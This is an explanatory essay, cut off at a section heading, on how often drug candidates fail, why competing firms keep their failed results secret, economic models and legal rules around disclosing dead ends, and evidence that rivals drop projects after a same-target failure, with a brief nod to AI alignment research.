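# Sharing failed results among competing drug developers, and whether AI alignment organizations could do the same

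## How drugs fail, and who finds out

Drug developers try to turn a biological idea, such as "blocking this enzyme will slow this disease", into a medicine that a regulator will let them sell. They usually fail. *Need for NAMs* (Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues, 2026) gathered published failure rates going back to 1963 and found that about 91% of the candidates that entered human trials in the 2010s never reached the market, roughly the same share as in the 1960s. A successful drug takes more than 13 years on average to develop, and failures account for about three quarters of what companies spend on research and development.

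Competing drug companies often pursue the same biological idea at the same time. When one learns that the idea does not work, the others may keep enrolling patients to test it for years. Companies do learn of some of their rivals' failures through public trial registries, regulators' letters, pooled databases of old trials and joint projects. The same problem can arise in AI alignment research, which aims to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. Separate organizations may try the same method without knowing of each other's failures. In either field, how much duplicated work sharing could prevent depends on what a given failure proves and who would have heard of it anyway.

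### From the laboratory to the regulator

A company might try to slow a disease by blocking an enzyme. Its chemists make and screen compounds, pick one that blocks the enzyme well, and give it to animals to look for toxic effects. If the compound fails at this stage, hardly anyone knows except the company's own scientists and perhaps a contract laboratory. Companies keep the results of all early-stage experiments to themselves, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the Wharton business school's online magazine.

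If the animals tolerate the compound, the company asks a regulator (in the United States, the Food and Drug Administration, or FDA) for permission to test it in people. In phase I, doctors give the drug to a small group, often healthy volunteers, mainly to find a safe dose. The regulator and the doctors who run the trial now hear of serious harms, but they don't tell competitors. Investors will hear of a phase I failure if the company is small and the drug makes up much of its value. A large company can drop the drug from the list of projects on its website, and an attentive rival will notice that it is gone but won't learn why.

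Phase II brings the first real evidence of whether the drug helps patients. Researchers usually compare patients who take the drug with a control arm of patients who receive a placebo or standard care. Phase III repeats the comparison on a larger scale, across many hospitals, to confirm the effect. US law requires companies to list most trials from phase II onward on a public registry, so rivals know that the trials exist. By phase III a failure is hard to hide, and a publicly traded company will normally announce it in a press release, but it may never publish the underlying data. *Responsible use of negative research outcomes* (Yu, 2021) cites a study of late-stage drugs in which more than half of the failures for lack of efficacy or safety remained unpublished.

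A drug that passes phase III goes to the regulator for review. If the FDA refuses to approve it, the agency explains why in a letter to the company. For decades, rivals mostly saw only what the company chose to announce about that letter.

*Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (Chancellor, 2024) gives success rates for 10,954 development programs between 2014 and 2023, counting each pairing of a drug with a disease as one program. At those rates, 1,000 programs that start phase I would progress as follows.

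| Stage | Programs that enter | Share that move on | Programs that stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 1,000 | 47.3% | 527 |
| Phase II | 473 | 28.0% | 341 |
| Phase III | 132 | 55.0% | 60 |
| Regulator's review | 73 | 91.8% | 6 |

Of 1,000 programs, 67 end in an approved drug. About 93% of the other 933 stop in phase I or phase II, before failure becomes hard to hide. This has probably not changed much since. *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) reports, using a different company's data, that industry-wide success rates in 2025 were no different from the year before.

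The share of programs that passed phase I fell from more than 75% in 2006–08 to less than 40% in 2021–23. Chancellor's explanation is that companies now enroll patients in phase I, look for early signs of benefit and stop sooner when they see none. This is sensible for the company, which avoids the cost of a larger trial, but more of the evidence about whether an idea works now comes from a stage that rivals and other outsiders can barely see.

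### What a failure is evidence of

Suppose the enzyme drug fails in phase II, perhaps because blocking the enzyme does nothing for the disease. In that case, every company with its own drug that blocks the enzyme should want to know.

But perhaps the idea behind the drug was right and the molecule was bad. It may have damaged the liver, or too little of it may have reached the diseased tissue. A competitor whose molecule is chemically similar then has much more reason to worry than one whose molecule is unrelated.

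The trial itself may also have been flawed, with too few patients, too low a dose or the wrong measure of success. Yu counts flawed or badly run trials among negative outcomes even when their results look good. A rival that hears about such a trial should design a better one and hardly change its opinion of the idea.

Finally, the company may have stopped for reasons that have little to do with biology, such as a merger, a lack of money, or a belief that too many similar drugs were on the way. Chancellor names lack of market potential as a leading cause of discontinuation. That is useful commercial information, but Rea and Pollozi (2019), in *Pharma's 'Failure for Business' Plan*, point out that a drug shelved because of a sales forecast may still be a good medicine, and another company might make a different forecast.

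The phase in which a drug fails suggests why it failed. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of cancer drug design, explains that phase I mainly tests the molecule, including whether it is safe and whether the body absorbs and clears it as hoped, while phase II tests the biological idea behind it. Drugs designed with the help of AI passed phase I 80–90% of the time, well above the historical average, but passed phase II about 40% of the time, close to the usual rate. Roland found the same pattern among small companies, where programs that used AI had a 75% success rate in phase I and no advantage in phase II. Both samples are small, but the pattern is what one would expect if better chemistry produces better molecules without reducing the uncertainty about the biology.

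Published figures on how often each kind of failure occurs seem to contradict one another. Filipova and colleagues attribute about 77% of failures to biology, mostly poor efficacy or safety, and 23.5% to commercial, strategic and other reasons. Several of them work for organizations that promote alternatives to animal testing, and a high biological share helps their case that animal tests predict poorly. But they registered their method in advance, and their categories are reasonable. Epistemic AI (2026), a company announcing its own journal article, examined 3,180 phase II and III trials that sponsors terminated between 2013 and 2023. It found that business and strategic reasons had overtaken lack of efficacy as the leading cause of termination, and that the termination rate had doubled from 11% to 22%.

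Much of the disagreement comes from what each group counted. Lists of terminated trials leave out many biological failures, because a trial can run to its planned end and find that the drug has no benefit. They include many trials that stopped because they could not find enough patients. *Genetic factors associated with reasons for clinical trial stoppage* reports that 7.9% of studies stopped early, and that only 12.7% of those stopped because of efficacy or safety, or about one study in a hundred overall. Poor recruitment was also the most common reason in other counts of terminated trials. In an analysis by Clinical Trials Arena, it accounted for 25.4% of terminations between 2010 and 2021, while lack of efficacy accounted for 7.3%. It accounted for a third of the 420 halted phase III trials that Rea and Pollozi looked at.

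A rival who sees the word "terminated" on a registry learns little about biology, and the entry often gives no explanation. *Analysis of the discontinuation and nonpublication of neurooncological randomized clinical trials* found that 33 of 57 discontinued brain cancer trials gave no reason on the US registry. The researchers wrote to ask about 24 of them and received two explanations. *Discontinuation and nonpublication analysis of chronic pain randomized controlled trials* found no stated reason for 53 of 112 discontinued trials.

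A drug can return to trials after it fails. BioWorld reported in May 2025 that Grin Therapeutics was taking a new version of radiprodil into phase III, with $140 million from investors, 15 years after the original failed in phase II as a treatment for nerve pain. A rival that had concluded from the earlier failure that the compound wasn't worth developing for any use would have been wrong.

### Duplicated failure and useful replication

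A second trial of a failed idea is sometimes worth running, and a simple calculation shows when.

Suppose an idea has a 30% chance of being right, and a company tests it in a trial with a 5% false-positive rate and 80% power. The trial will fail 95% of the time if the idea is wrong and 20% of the time if it is right. Of 1,000 such ideas, 300 would be right and 700 wrong. The trials would fail for 60 right ideas and 665 wrong ones, making 725 failures. After one failed trial, the chance that the idea is right falls from 30% to 60/725, or about 8%.

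In general, for an idea with prior probability p, by Bayes' theorem:

P(right, given a failed trial) = p × (1 − power) / [p × (1 − power) + (1 − p) × (1 − false-positive rate)]

A second independent failure brings the chance down to about 2%. But if the first trial had only 50% power, perhaps because it enrolled too few patients, one failure leaves the chance at about 18%. Two failures with 50% power leave it at about 11%, still higher than after a single failure in the higher-powered trial.

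Whether the next company's trial is a waste depends on what that company would do if it knew about the failure. A rival might pay for a trial only if it thinks the idea has at least a 15% chance of being right. If it learned that the idea had failed in a trial with 80% power, it would stop. If nobody told it, it would still believe in the original 30%, run its own trial and most likely fail too. This is duplicated failure, which means spending on an approach that another organization has already found not to work, when the spender would have stopped or changed course had it known. If the failed trial had only 50% power, the same rival would go ahead even after learning of the failure, ideally with a larger trial. That is replication, repeating a test on purpose to check whether its result holds, and an exchange of failures should not discourage it.

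The example also shows why it matters to distinguish negative results from null results, which can look identical in a press release. A negative result is a finding that an approach does not work, or does harm, under the conditions of the test. A null result means that the study detected no effect, either because there is none or because the study was too weak to detect it.

So far the example treats a trial of a molecule as a trial of the idea, which is too generous. Suppose there is only a 60% chance that the molecule is good enough to test the idea, and that a bad molecule succeeds only by a false positive. A trial with 80% power to detect a working drug then has only 50% power as a test of the idea (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.50), and the chance that the idea is right is back at 18% after one failure. A second failure with the same molecule lowers that chance only to about 15%, since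 a bad molecule will keep failing whether the idea is right or not. A second failure with a different molecule, which has its own 60% chance of being good enough, lowers it to about 11%. The rival therefore needs to know how many patients took part, at what dose, and whether the drug reached its target, because knowing only that the trial failed is worth much less.

### Lorcainide

The best-known case of harm from an unpublished trial involves the heart drug lorcainide. In the 1970s doctors knew that abnormal heart rhythms often came before death in people who had just had a heart attack, and that some drugs suppressed these rhythms. It seemed obvious that the drugs would save lives. Around 1980 a group in Nottingham, England, tested lorcainide in about 100 patients. John Hampton, the group's senior member, told the story in 2015 in *Therapeutic fashion and publication bias*, an article for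 the James Lind Library, which documents the history of medical testing.

Patients on lorcainide had significantly fewer serious rhythm disturbances than patients on placebo, as the trial's designers had wanted. But 9 of the 48 patients on lorcainide died, compared with 1 of the 47 on placebo.

Hampton explains that the group was not alarmed because the overall death rate, about 10%, was what they had expected, the deaths followed no pattern, and they had seen small trials produce odd results before. They also had not named death in advance as an outcome to test, and by the rules of trial design, which still hold, such a surprise was only a hypothesis for the next study. So they put it down to chance. If lorcainide had no effect on deaths, a split at least as uneven as this one, in either direction, would turn up about 1.5% of the time. That is suggestive, but a trial allows many unplanned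 comparisons, and some will look striking by luck.

They did try to publish, but *The Lancet* and two or three cardiology journals rejected the paper at once. The manufacturer dropped lorcainide for commercial reasons which, Hampton insists, had nothing to do with the trial, and the group moved on to other work. *The effect of lorcainide on arrhythmias and survival* (Cowley, Skene and colleagues, 1993) presented the results 13 years later as an example of publication bias. By then large trials had shown that related drugs raised mortality, and an overview by Teo, Yusuf and Furberg (1993) linked routine use of the whole class after a heart attack to more deaths. Testing Treatments' *Drugs to correct heart rhythm abnormalities in patients having a heart attack* repeats an estimate that these drugs caused tens of thousands of premature deaths a year in the United States alone at the peak of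 their use in the late 1980s.

This was a failure of the idea, but it looked like a problem with one molecule, or like no problem at all. Other manufacturers learned nothing when lorcainide was dropped for commercial reasons, but they would have learned something about their own drugs from the nine deaths.

Publishing the lorcainide trial would probably have saved fewer lives than is usually suggested. Chalmers, who had often used the case to argue for publishing every well-conducted trial, notes in *The true lorcainide story* (2015) that reviews from the late 1980s already showed these drugs were likely to be lethal, even without the lorcainide data, and that doctors went on prescribing them. The evidence was less clear-cut than this implies. A 1988 review of 14 trials put the odds of early death about a third higher on the drugs, but its margin of error ran from a 2% reduction to a 95%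 increase. A review of eight hospital trials the following year did find a significant increase. Hampton thinks the lorcainide result would have strengthened both reviews, which seems right, since nine of the ten deaths in that small trial were on the drug. But publication would not have guaranteed that doctors stopped prescribing the drugs.

*Testing Treatments* cites lorcainide when it blames commercial motives for some of these trials going unpublished, but by Hampton's account, journals rejected the paper. That is unusual, because far more often researchers never submit the paper. *Reporting bias in medical research* (McGauran, Wieseler and colleagues, 2010) describes a follow-up of 124 unpublished studies, of which journals had rejected only six.

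### The $7 billion estimate

Daniel Zweidler, a consultant and former senior vice president at the drug company Merck, told a Wharton conference that the industry wastes $7 billion a year "on repeating experiments that somebody has already done".

Knowledge at Wharton's report of the talk gives no method, data or source for the number. The number is also broader than duplicated failure, because repeated experiments include deliberate replications and experiments that first failed for reasons that would not have deterred a second company. To estimate duplicated failure, one would have to find the trials that companies began after a rival's failure, then subtract those whose sponsors would have gone ahead anyway. Zweidler has worked inside a large company and may well have the right order of magnitude, but the number is an executive's guess and too weak to support a cost-benefit case. Yu quotes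 a larger number from the European Patent Office, $20 billion a year, but that is the cost of developing technologies that already exist elsewhere, so it measures duplicated success rather than duplicated failure.

Zweidler's proposal is more useful than the estimate. Companies and universities would form a partnership, share everything they learned about a drug from discovery through phase II, and release the data publicly six months later, with no patents on the molecule. Research after phase II would stay private. By Chancellor's figures, about 93% of clinical failures would fall within the shared stages.

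## Why a firm keeps a dead end to itself

Zweidler's partnership would require companies to share knowledge that they now keep secret. A failed project earns nothing, but hiding the failure gives a company an advantage. A rival that still believes in the idea keeps spending time and money on it, which makes it a weaker competitor on the next project.

*The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition* (Akcigit and Liu, 2016) presents an economic model of firms' silence about dead ends and the resulting waste. Their 2013 working paper of the same title applies the model to drug development and estimates the resulting losses.

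### Two firms and two research lines

In the model, two firms race on a risky research line and can switch to a safe one. *The Role of Information in Competitive Experimentation* (Akcigit and Liu, 2011), an earlier version of the paper, gives a new approach to curing HIV or cancer as an example of the risky line and a small improvement to an existing drug as an example of the safe one.

The first firm to finish the safe line is certain to earn a modest prize. The risky line brings a much larger prize if the idea behind it is right and nothing if it is wrong. Both firms start with the same estimate of the chance that the idea is right, and it is high enough to make the risky line the better bet, so both begin there. Results arrive at random times, but sooner on average for the stronger firm. A firm that gets a result on the risky line learns whether it has a drug or a dead end.

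A firm patents its successes, so everyone sees them, but nobody else sees its dead ends or knows which line it is working on. A firm that reaches a dead end therefore moves quietly to the safe line and has it to itself for a while. If it announced the dead end, its rival would move too, and the two would race for the safe prize. The firm therefore gains by staying silent unless the safe prize is worth nothing.

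The rival can only draw conclusions from the lack of news. Suppose the other firm gets results at a rate of λ per month. If the idea is right, t months of silence mean that the other firm has had no result, which has probability e^(−λt). If the idea is wrong, there is a second possibility: the other firm found the dead end and has not yet finished the safe line. That adds λt × e^(−λt). By Bayes' theorem, if the idea had probability p of being right at the start:

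P(right, after t months of silence) = p / [1 + (1 − p) × λt]

Akcigit and Liu chose their numbers to fit drug trials in the late 1990s. The risky idea has about a 17% chance of being right and would be worth $1.4 billion, while the safe prize is $87 million. The stronger firm gets results at a rate of 6.5% a month and the weaker one at 2.6%. After 36 months without word of a result from the stronger firm, the weaker firm's estimate that the risky idea is right falls from 17% to just under 6%. For the weaker firm, a result on the risky line is then worth about $79 million on average, plus about $8 million for the chance to compete for the safe prize afterward. That equals the $87 million it could get from a result on the safe line, so it switches. The stronger firm learns less from the silence of a slower rival and stays on the risky line until it has a result.

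When firms don't disclose their dead ends, one may keep working on a line of research that its rival already knows is dead. The weaker firm may also abandon a good line only because it has heard nothing. Neither loss would happen if firms announced their dead ends.

### What the silence costs

With these numbers, the two firms together spend 14.9 years on the risky line for each drug it yields. Sharing their dead ends would cut that to 11 years and lower the cost per drug from $499 million to $382 million. Repeating a dead end wastes an average of 9.6 months for the weaker firm and 11.4 months for the stronger one.

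Repeated dead ends account for nearly all of the firms' loss. When the safe prize is worth $10 million after research costs, they account for $21.9 million and early abandonment for only $44,000. But these sums leave out the effect on patients. Akcigit and Liu estimate that early abandonment delays a discovery on the risky line by almost four years.

In the model, a safe prize worth $1 after costs is enough to keep the firms silent, at a loss of $19.3 million, or 12% of what they could have earned together. This happens because silence costs the firms nothing and nothing favors disclosure. In a real company, one scientist's wish to publish would outweigh the dollar. Still, the result shows that disclosure can break down even when companies are not fierce competitors.

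None of these figures measures actual duplication. The working paper's introduction cites an industry report for the claim that most of the cost of a new drug, which can exceed $1 billion, comes from firms repeating each other's early failures. The 2011 version cites the same report for a much weaker claim, that most of the money is spent on trial and error, and a company can do a lot of trial and error without repeating another firm's failures.

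The model probably counts some useful replication as waste, because it assumes that every dead end is conclusive. It also assumes that both firms have the same second-best project. If one would move on to asthma and the other to diabetes, neither would gain much from the other's delay. However, Chancellor's more recent figures put the success rate at about one in fifteen, so there may be more dead ends to hide than the model assumes.

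Secrecy can also make firms slow to start. *Negative Results in Science* (Bobtcheff, Levy and Mariotti) models two players who each receive private evidence about a risky project and compete to invest first. A player about to go first must consider that the other may have held back because of bad news. Both therefore wait for stronger evidence than they would need if the news were public.

### Paying firms to report

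Akcigit and Liu show that, in their model, payments could get firms to disclose dead ends. The firms sign up with a mediator and put money into a neutral account. The first to find a dead end reports it and collects a fixed price from the other, and then both move to the safe line. The price must be high enough that a firm gains nothing by hiding a dead end or by leaving the scheme without reporting it. Each firm must also expect to do at least as well inside the scheme as outside. Prices that meet these conditions always exist, because sharing increases the total the two firms have to divide.

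The payments needed to get firms to disclose dead ends can be low. When the safe prize is worth $10 million after costs, the cheapest workable scheme pays the weaker firm $4.7 million for disclosing a dead end and the stronger firm $1.8 million, and it recovers about $22 million of losses. The weaker firm gets more because disclosing one brings a stronger competitor onto the safe line.

But for the scheme to work, someone must be able to verify a dead end, a task Akcigit and Liu compare to checking the data behind a journal article. The mediator must also know how fast each firm works and what both prizes are worth. And if one firm leaves the scheme, the other must not infer that the first has found something, which is hard to imagine among real competitors. Akcigit and Liu wanted to find out whether trading dead ends could work in principle, and they do not suggest that the scheme is practical.

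### A sale that would suit both sides

A simpler example shows what firms could gain from such a trade. Firms A and B are competing for a prize worth 100, and B is still pursuing an approach that A has found to be a dead end. If A stays silent, it wins with probability 0.8, while B wins with probability 0.2 and wastes 20 on the dead end. If A tells B, each wins with probability 0.5 and B saves the 20.

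| | A expects | B expects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stays silent | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| A tells B for free | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| A sells the news for 40 | 90 | 10 | 100 |

Telling B about the failure costs A 30 and is worth 50 to B, so any price between 30 and 50 leaves both better off. The difference of 20 is what B would have wasted on the dead end. The other 30 moves from A to B, because A's chance of winning falls by as much as B's rises. If B had already spent the 20, the news would help B only as much as it hurt A, and no price would leave both better off. The best time to sell news of a failure is therefore early, when the rival still has most of its spending ahead of it.

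### Why the sale rarely happens

The first obstacle is Arrow's information paradox, which the economist Kenneth Arrow described in 1962. Buyers cannot tell what information is worth until they hear it, and once they have heard it, they have no reason to pay.

People who sell inventions have ways around the paradox. *Rewarding Failure*, a paper Guerra, Parisi and Sawicki presented in 2024, describes a small biotech company that wants a large one to develop its drug. The small company can reveal the disease, the biological target and some early test results while keeping the structure of the molecule secret. If the large company is interested, it pays for the rest. This doesn't work for a dead end, because once A offers to sell B a failure in B's own field, B can guess most of what it would be paying for. A also may not know that B is a potential customer, because B keeps its own research secret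 too.

A could also lie. If A tells B that a promising line of research has failed, B may drop it, leaving A with both the payment and one less competitor. Suppose B thinks there is a 50% chance that A is telling the truth, and that a false report would be worthless but harmless. The report is then worth only 25 to B, less than the 30 that A needs. B would have to be at least 60% sure before any price could suit both firms, and more than that if a false report could do damage. Even an honest seller may be wrong, and B could ask for the data, but B might then learn how A designs its molecules and runs its tests.

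Finally, B could pass the news on. If a third firm heard it and all three then competed on equal terms, A's chance of winning would fall to one in three. A would then lose about 47 by telling B, and B would gain only about 33, so no price would suit both. A contract could forbid B from telling anyone, but A would have trouble proving a breach. Competition law may also restrict what rivals can tell each other about their projects.

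Shalem and Trajtenberg (2018), in *The Market for R&D Failures*, are more hopeful. They identify when two competitors would both gain from trading information about their failures, and design ways to trade that account for obstacles such as moral hazard (here, the temptation to cheat once someone else is paying). They expect such a market to lower research costs and speed up discoveries, but their case is also theoretical.

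A patent can let a firm sell its failed results along with the compound they concern. Guerra and colleagues give the example of a startup that has patented a compound, finds that it fails against one disease, and sells the patent to a company that wants to try it against another. The startup can safely reveal the structure because nobody else may use the compound. But the buyer is mainly paying for the compound, and competitors with different compounds for the first disease still learn nothing.

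### Failures as trade secrets

Information is a trade secret if it is valuable because others do not generally know it and its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The official commentary on the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, the model for most US states' trade secret laws, says that this can include the results of long and expensive research proving that a process does not work. Lawyers call such knowledge negative know-how. Yu argues that failed drug research fits the definition well, since it could save a competitor a lot of money and would be hard for the competitor to discover alone.

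Trade secret law forbids others from improperly taking or using a firm's secret, but it lets a competitor run its own experiments and reach the same dead end.

The protection is weak even against improper use. If a competitor steals a recipe, the owner may recognize the product, but a competitor that learns of a dead end simply avoids it. Guerra and colleagues imagine a scientist who knows from a previous job that one of three possible Alzheimer's treatments is toxic. At a new company, the scientist argues for one of the other two and never mentions the first. The old employer would have great difficulty proving that the scientist had used that knowledge. In the best-known exception, downloads left a trail. The self-driving car company Waymo accused a former engineer of downloading large amounts of confidential material, probably including records of failures, before leaving for a venture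 that Uber soon bought. The case settled in 2018 for about $245 million.

Some US courts have tried to prevent such leaks by temporarily barring people from new jobs where, the courts reasoned, they would inevitably use what they knew. In 1998 a Utah court barred a former employee of the software company Novell from competing work for 18 months, partly because of such negative knowledge. Most of these orders last a few months at most, which is sensible because the rule, taken to its limit, could force scientists to watch a new employer repeat a failure they had already seen, since a warning would break the law.

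Trade secret law also does little to help a company sell its failures. With each sale, more firms know about the failure, and once enough of an industry knows something, the law no longer protects it as a secret. Guerra and colleagues think that in an industry of ten firms, protection would probably end by the time five of them knew.

Patent law gives companies another reason to keep failures secret. A company can patent an invention only if it was not obvious, and US courts treat other people's failed attempts as evidence that an invention was not obvious. A company that publishes its failure may therefore help a rival get a patent. Late in a race, publishing can have the opposite effect. If published failures have ruled out all but a few options, a court may decide that the remaining ones were obvious to try and refuse the winner a patent. A company that has lost the race might then publish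 its failures to keep the market open or, less likely, out of spite.

### Proposals to pay for failures

Some evidence suggests that outsiders learn from failed projects. *The Value of Failures in Pharmaceutical R&D* compares how often later patents cite the patents behind different drug projects. Patents from terminated projects receive fewer citations than those from successful ones, but more than patents with no clinical or preclinical information. Citations are a rough measure of learning, but they suggest that failures have value for which companies currently receive nothing.

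Guerra and colleagues model a race in which firms try different approaches one after another and only one approach works. Suppose there are five firms, five approaches and a prize of 100. The first firm has a 20% chance of success. If it fails and publishes, the second has a 25% chance, because it can rule out one approach. The first failure raises each of the four remaining firms' chances by five percentage points, which is worth 5 to each firm and 20 in total. A subsidy of 20 for publishing the failure would give the first firm the right incentive to do the research.

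They compare this subsidy with three alternatives. If firms get neither protection nor payment, they are tempted to wait and learn from each other's failures. Trade secrets remove that temptation, but firms then can't learn from each other at all, and total investment is the lowest of the four. A "negative patent", a tradable right to the knowledge of a failure, would do better, especially if sellers could bargain for a high price. The subsidy does best, and its advantage grows when many firms work at the same time, because they can all learn from a published failure at once.

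They also conclude that the subsidy should shrink as the race goes on, because fewer firms remain to benefit. Their formula supports this only if there are at least roughly twice as many approaches as firms. In the example with five firms and five approaches, the fourth failure raises the last firm's chance from 50% to 100%, so it is worth 50, more than twice as much as the first.

A bigger problem is that firms in this model leave the race when they fail, so they lose nothing by disclosing and any payment will persuade them. Firm A in the earlier example is still competing and would need at least 30 to disclose. A subsidy equal to what the news is worth to other firms could be too small to persuade A, and firms in A's position have the most reason to keep quiet.

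A government also wouldn't know how much to pay, because the value of a failure depends on what other companies would otherwise have tried, which only they know. Guerra and colleagues admit this, and also that a firm might do cheap, careless research and claim the subsidy for a dead end. Feldman, in *Incentivizing Failure*, objects more broadly to the idea that drug patents should compensate companies for their failures, which she says gives them an incentive to fail more. Her objection is strong when payments cover the cost of failed research, but weaker when they reflect only what learning of the failure is worth to others. In Akcigit and Liu's drug example, a firm spends $63 million on average to get a result, so nobody would do honest research just to collect $4.7 million for a dead end, though sham research could still be profitable.

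Guerra and colleagues suggest something like property listings for a market without subsidies. A seller would post the general aim of its failed research, with the time and money it took. A trusted intermediary would compare the details with a buyer's plans and estimate what the information is worth. The buyer would see the details only after agreeing to pay. This deals with Arrow's paradox quite well, provided that companies will show an outsider their most secret plans, but it does not stop the buyer from sharing the result with others.

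Yu proposes a members' club for antibiotic research. Companies would have to contribute their own failures to see those of other members. They would owe each other a duty of confidentiality but keep the rights to whatever they later invented. A blockchain, a shared record that is hard to alter, would track who contributed what. If a member succeeded with the help of another's failure, the contributor would get a share of the revenue. Nobody would have to value a failure in advance, which avoids much of the paradox. But the record could not show whether a contribution was true, or whether a company succeeded because it had avoided a particular dead end. Members could also contribute outdated failures and hold back recent ones. Yu acknowledges that critics of such pools doubt companies will share anything valuable.

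Antibiotics are a sensible place to try sharing failed results because they earn little. If the prize in the earlier example were 40 instead of 100, telling B about the dead end would cost A only 12 and would still save B the 20 it was about to waste.

Nobody appears to have built a paid exchange of this kind. Yu's platform was only a design when it was published in 2021. Guerra and colleagues found little evidence of companies trading failed results at all. Antibiotic research had open-sharing initiatives, including the Shared Platform for Antibiotic Research and Knowledge, but Yu judged that they had yet to show wide success.

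### Pressures to disclose

Companies do announce many of their late failures, largely because of investors. In the European Union, a listed company must publish information that would significantly move its share price as soon as possible, with limited exceptions. US law has no such general rule, but companies must not mislead investors, so one that has called a drug promising and then hides a failed trial risks a lawsuit. But a large company can often argue that a single early failure makes no difference to its value, and a private company has no public shareholders to inform.

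Reputation is a weaker incentive to report failures in business than elsewhere. An academic who reports a failure can add a publication to a CV, but a company's managers get little credit for documenting one well. The company's scientists may want to publish, and doctors may be less willing to recruit patients for a company known to bury results, but neither group can usually force a disclosure. Armed forces, by contrast, can order their members to report failures. Guerra and colleagues describe how Italy's military created a duty to record failed flight operations in a database that it shares with allies.

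The strongest argument for disclosure concerns the patients who volunteer for trials. They accept the risks partly so that others will learn from the results. The Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's code of research ethics, requires researchers to make negative and inconclusive results public as well as positive ones. Withholding results can also endanger volunteers in a rival's trial if their drug works the same way as one that has already done harm. The earlier example counts B's wasted 20 but not this risk. However, the declaration is not itself law. Yu wants public funders to require grant recipients to report negative results, and to publish those results if journals won't, but that would not cover research that companies pay for themselves.

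These pressures also lead companies to disclose different information. Investors mainly need to know that a drug has failed. A company can tell them in a short press release without revealing the trial details a competitor would need.

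## What rivals do when a failure becomes known

Even a short press release about a failed drug can change a competitor's plans. Suppose a company announces that its drug targeting an enzyme has failed in phase II, while a rival is testing its own drug against the same enzyme and the same disease. The rival has a reason to continue, because an approved drug would earn more with one fewer competitor. It also has a reason to stop, because the failure is evidence against the enzyme as a target and so makes approval less likely. In principle, either reason could matter more.

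*Trials and Terminations* (Krieger 2021) found that companies become more than twice as likely to drop their own project when a rival fails with the same approach to the same disease.

### Which failures make rivals stop

Krieger used a commercial database that tracks drugs using patents, press releases, trial registries and companies' project lists. He counted each pairing of a drug with a disease as one project and followed about 10,600 projects that entered phase II between 1997 and 2014. Two projects shared a market if they aimed to treat the same disease. They shared a technology if the drugs acted on the same biological target in the same way, for example by blocking the same enzyme.

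He then looked for announcements that a rival had dropped a project in phase II or III. He left out failures where a drug with the same target had already reached the market for that disease, because the approach had already been shown to work. For 95% of projects, at least one rival project for the same disease failed, but only about one in ten had a failed rival with the same target as well.

A simple count of projects that ended after a rival's failure would mislead, since some diseases are harder than others and projects are more likely to end at some ages than at others. Krieger therefore compared projects in the six months after a rival's failure with projects of the same age, for the same disease, that had no such recent news. This is a difference-in-differences design, which compares how two groups change over the same period so that anything affecting both equally cancels out. He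 combined it with a survival model, which estimates the chance that a project still alive at the start of a quarter will end during it:

exit rate = usual rate for that disease and project age × e^β

Here β measures how one kind of news affects the exit rate. For news that a drug for the same disease and target had failed, β was 0.739, so the exit rate rose by 109% (e^0.739 ≈ 2.09).

| The rival's failed project | Change in exit rate over the next six months |
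|---|---|
| Same disease, same target | +109% |
| Different disease, same target | +17–18% |
| Same disease, different target | No significant change |

When Krieger pooled all three kinds of failure, he found no effect, because failures with a different target are by far the most common and outweigh the rest. An exchange that told its members only that a competitor's Alzheimer's drug had failed would probably change few decisions.

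The 109% increase also starts from a low base. On average, a project had a 1.2% chance of ending in any given quarter. Doubling that still leaves about 95% of projects officially active six months after the most relevant kind of failure. Some of those have actually ended, because companies often stop work without announcing it. When Krieger also counted dormant projects as ended, the average rose to 4% a quarter and the results were similar. Doubling that rate would still leave more than 80% of projects active after six months.

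Companies responded differently depending on how much they already knew and how crowded the field was. Those with projects in phase III did not react to rivals' failures in phase II, presumably because they trusted their own larger body of data. In diseases with few competing projects, the failure of a rival drug with a different target made companies less likely to drop their own projects, which makes sense because losing one of two competitors helps a company much more than losing one of twenty.

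### Separating the news from a common cause

The most serious threat to Krieger's result is that two drugs with the same target may fail for the same reason. If blocking that target does nothing for the disease, both trials will fail. When they finish a few months apart, the second company will seem to react to the first company's news even if it ignored that news.

Krieger's best check uses the age of the projects. Half of all phase II trials last longer than ten quarters, so a project that has spent only six or eight quarters in phase II is unlikely to have final results of its own. When he limited the analysis to such young projects, a failure with the same disease and target had as large an effect as before. The effect of a failure in a different disease stayed about the same size but was no longer statistically significant. Leaving out projects close to the end of their own trials did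 not change the overall pattern. Exits also did not rise in the nine months before an announcement.

These checks do not rule out a common cause. Independent safety boards look at results while a trial is still running, and a toxic effect shared by every drug with the same target could show up early in both trials. Krieger also found that companies reacted about as strongly to failures without a press release as to failures with one, which he says suggests that a few well-publicized events do not drive the result. But if news of a failure causes the exits, one might expect more exits after publicized failures. The reactions may be similar because specialist services alert drug companies even when a rival quietly deletes a project from its website.

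In a few cases, companies have said why they stopped. In spring 2018, Incyte announced that its cancer drug epacadostat, which blocks an enzyme called IDO, had failed. NewLink Genetics then stopped a melanoma trial of its own IDO drug and cited epacadostat's failure in a similar setting. Bristol-Myers Squibb pulled out of three trials of an IDO drug it had obtained through a $1.25 billion acquisition, and cited new data on IDO. Together with the age check, such cases make it unlikely that a common cause explains most of the doubling. The smaller effect across diseases is less certain.

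### How much money the news redirected

To estimate the effect of this learning, Krieger simulated the projects' histories 1,000 times with the effect of same-target failures and 1,000 times without it. Companies had officially ended 2,550 of the projects during their first eight years in phase II. Without the news of same-target failures, they would have ended an average of 129 fewer, and the projects would have spent a total of 1,683 more quarters (3.7%) in phase II.

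He then took a phase II trial to cost $13 million and last ten quarters, which is $1.3 million a quarter. Multiplying that by 1,683 gives about $2.2 billion.

Krieger's figure averages roughly $120 million a year over 18 years, a small fraction of Zweidler's $7 billion. But Krieger's figure is money that companies have already moved because they heard about failures, so it is a poor measure of how much waste remains.

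Krieger's estimate could also be off by a lot in either direction. He based it on a cheap trial, and other estimates of a trial's cost run as high as $80 million, which would bring the total to more than $13 billion. He also leaves out the phase III trials that some of these projects would have gone on to. But a project can sit in phase II for years without an active trial, so some of the 1,683 quarters would have cost almost nothing. Finally, he assumes that companies would have started the same projects if they had expected never to hear about their rivals' failures, although his own theory implies that they would not.

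### Why learning from rivals can draw a crowd

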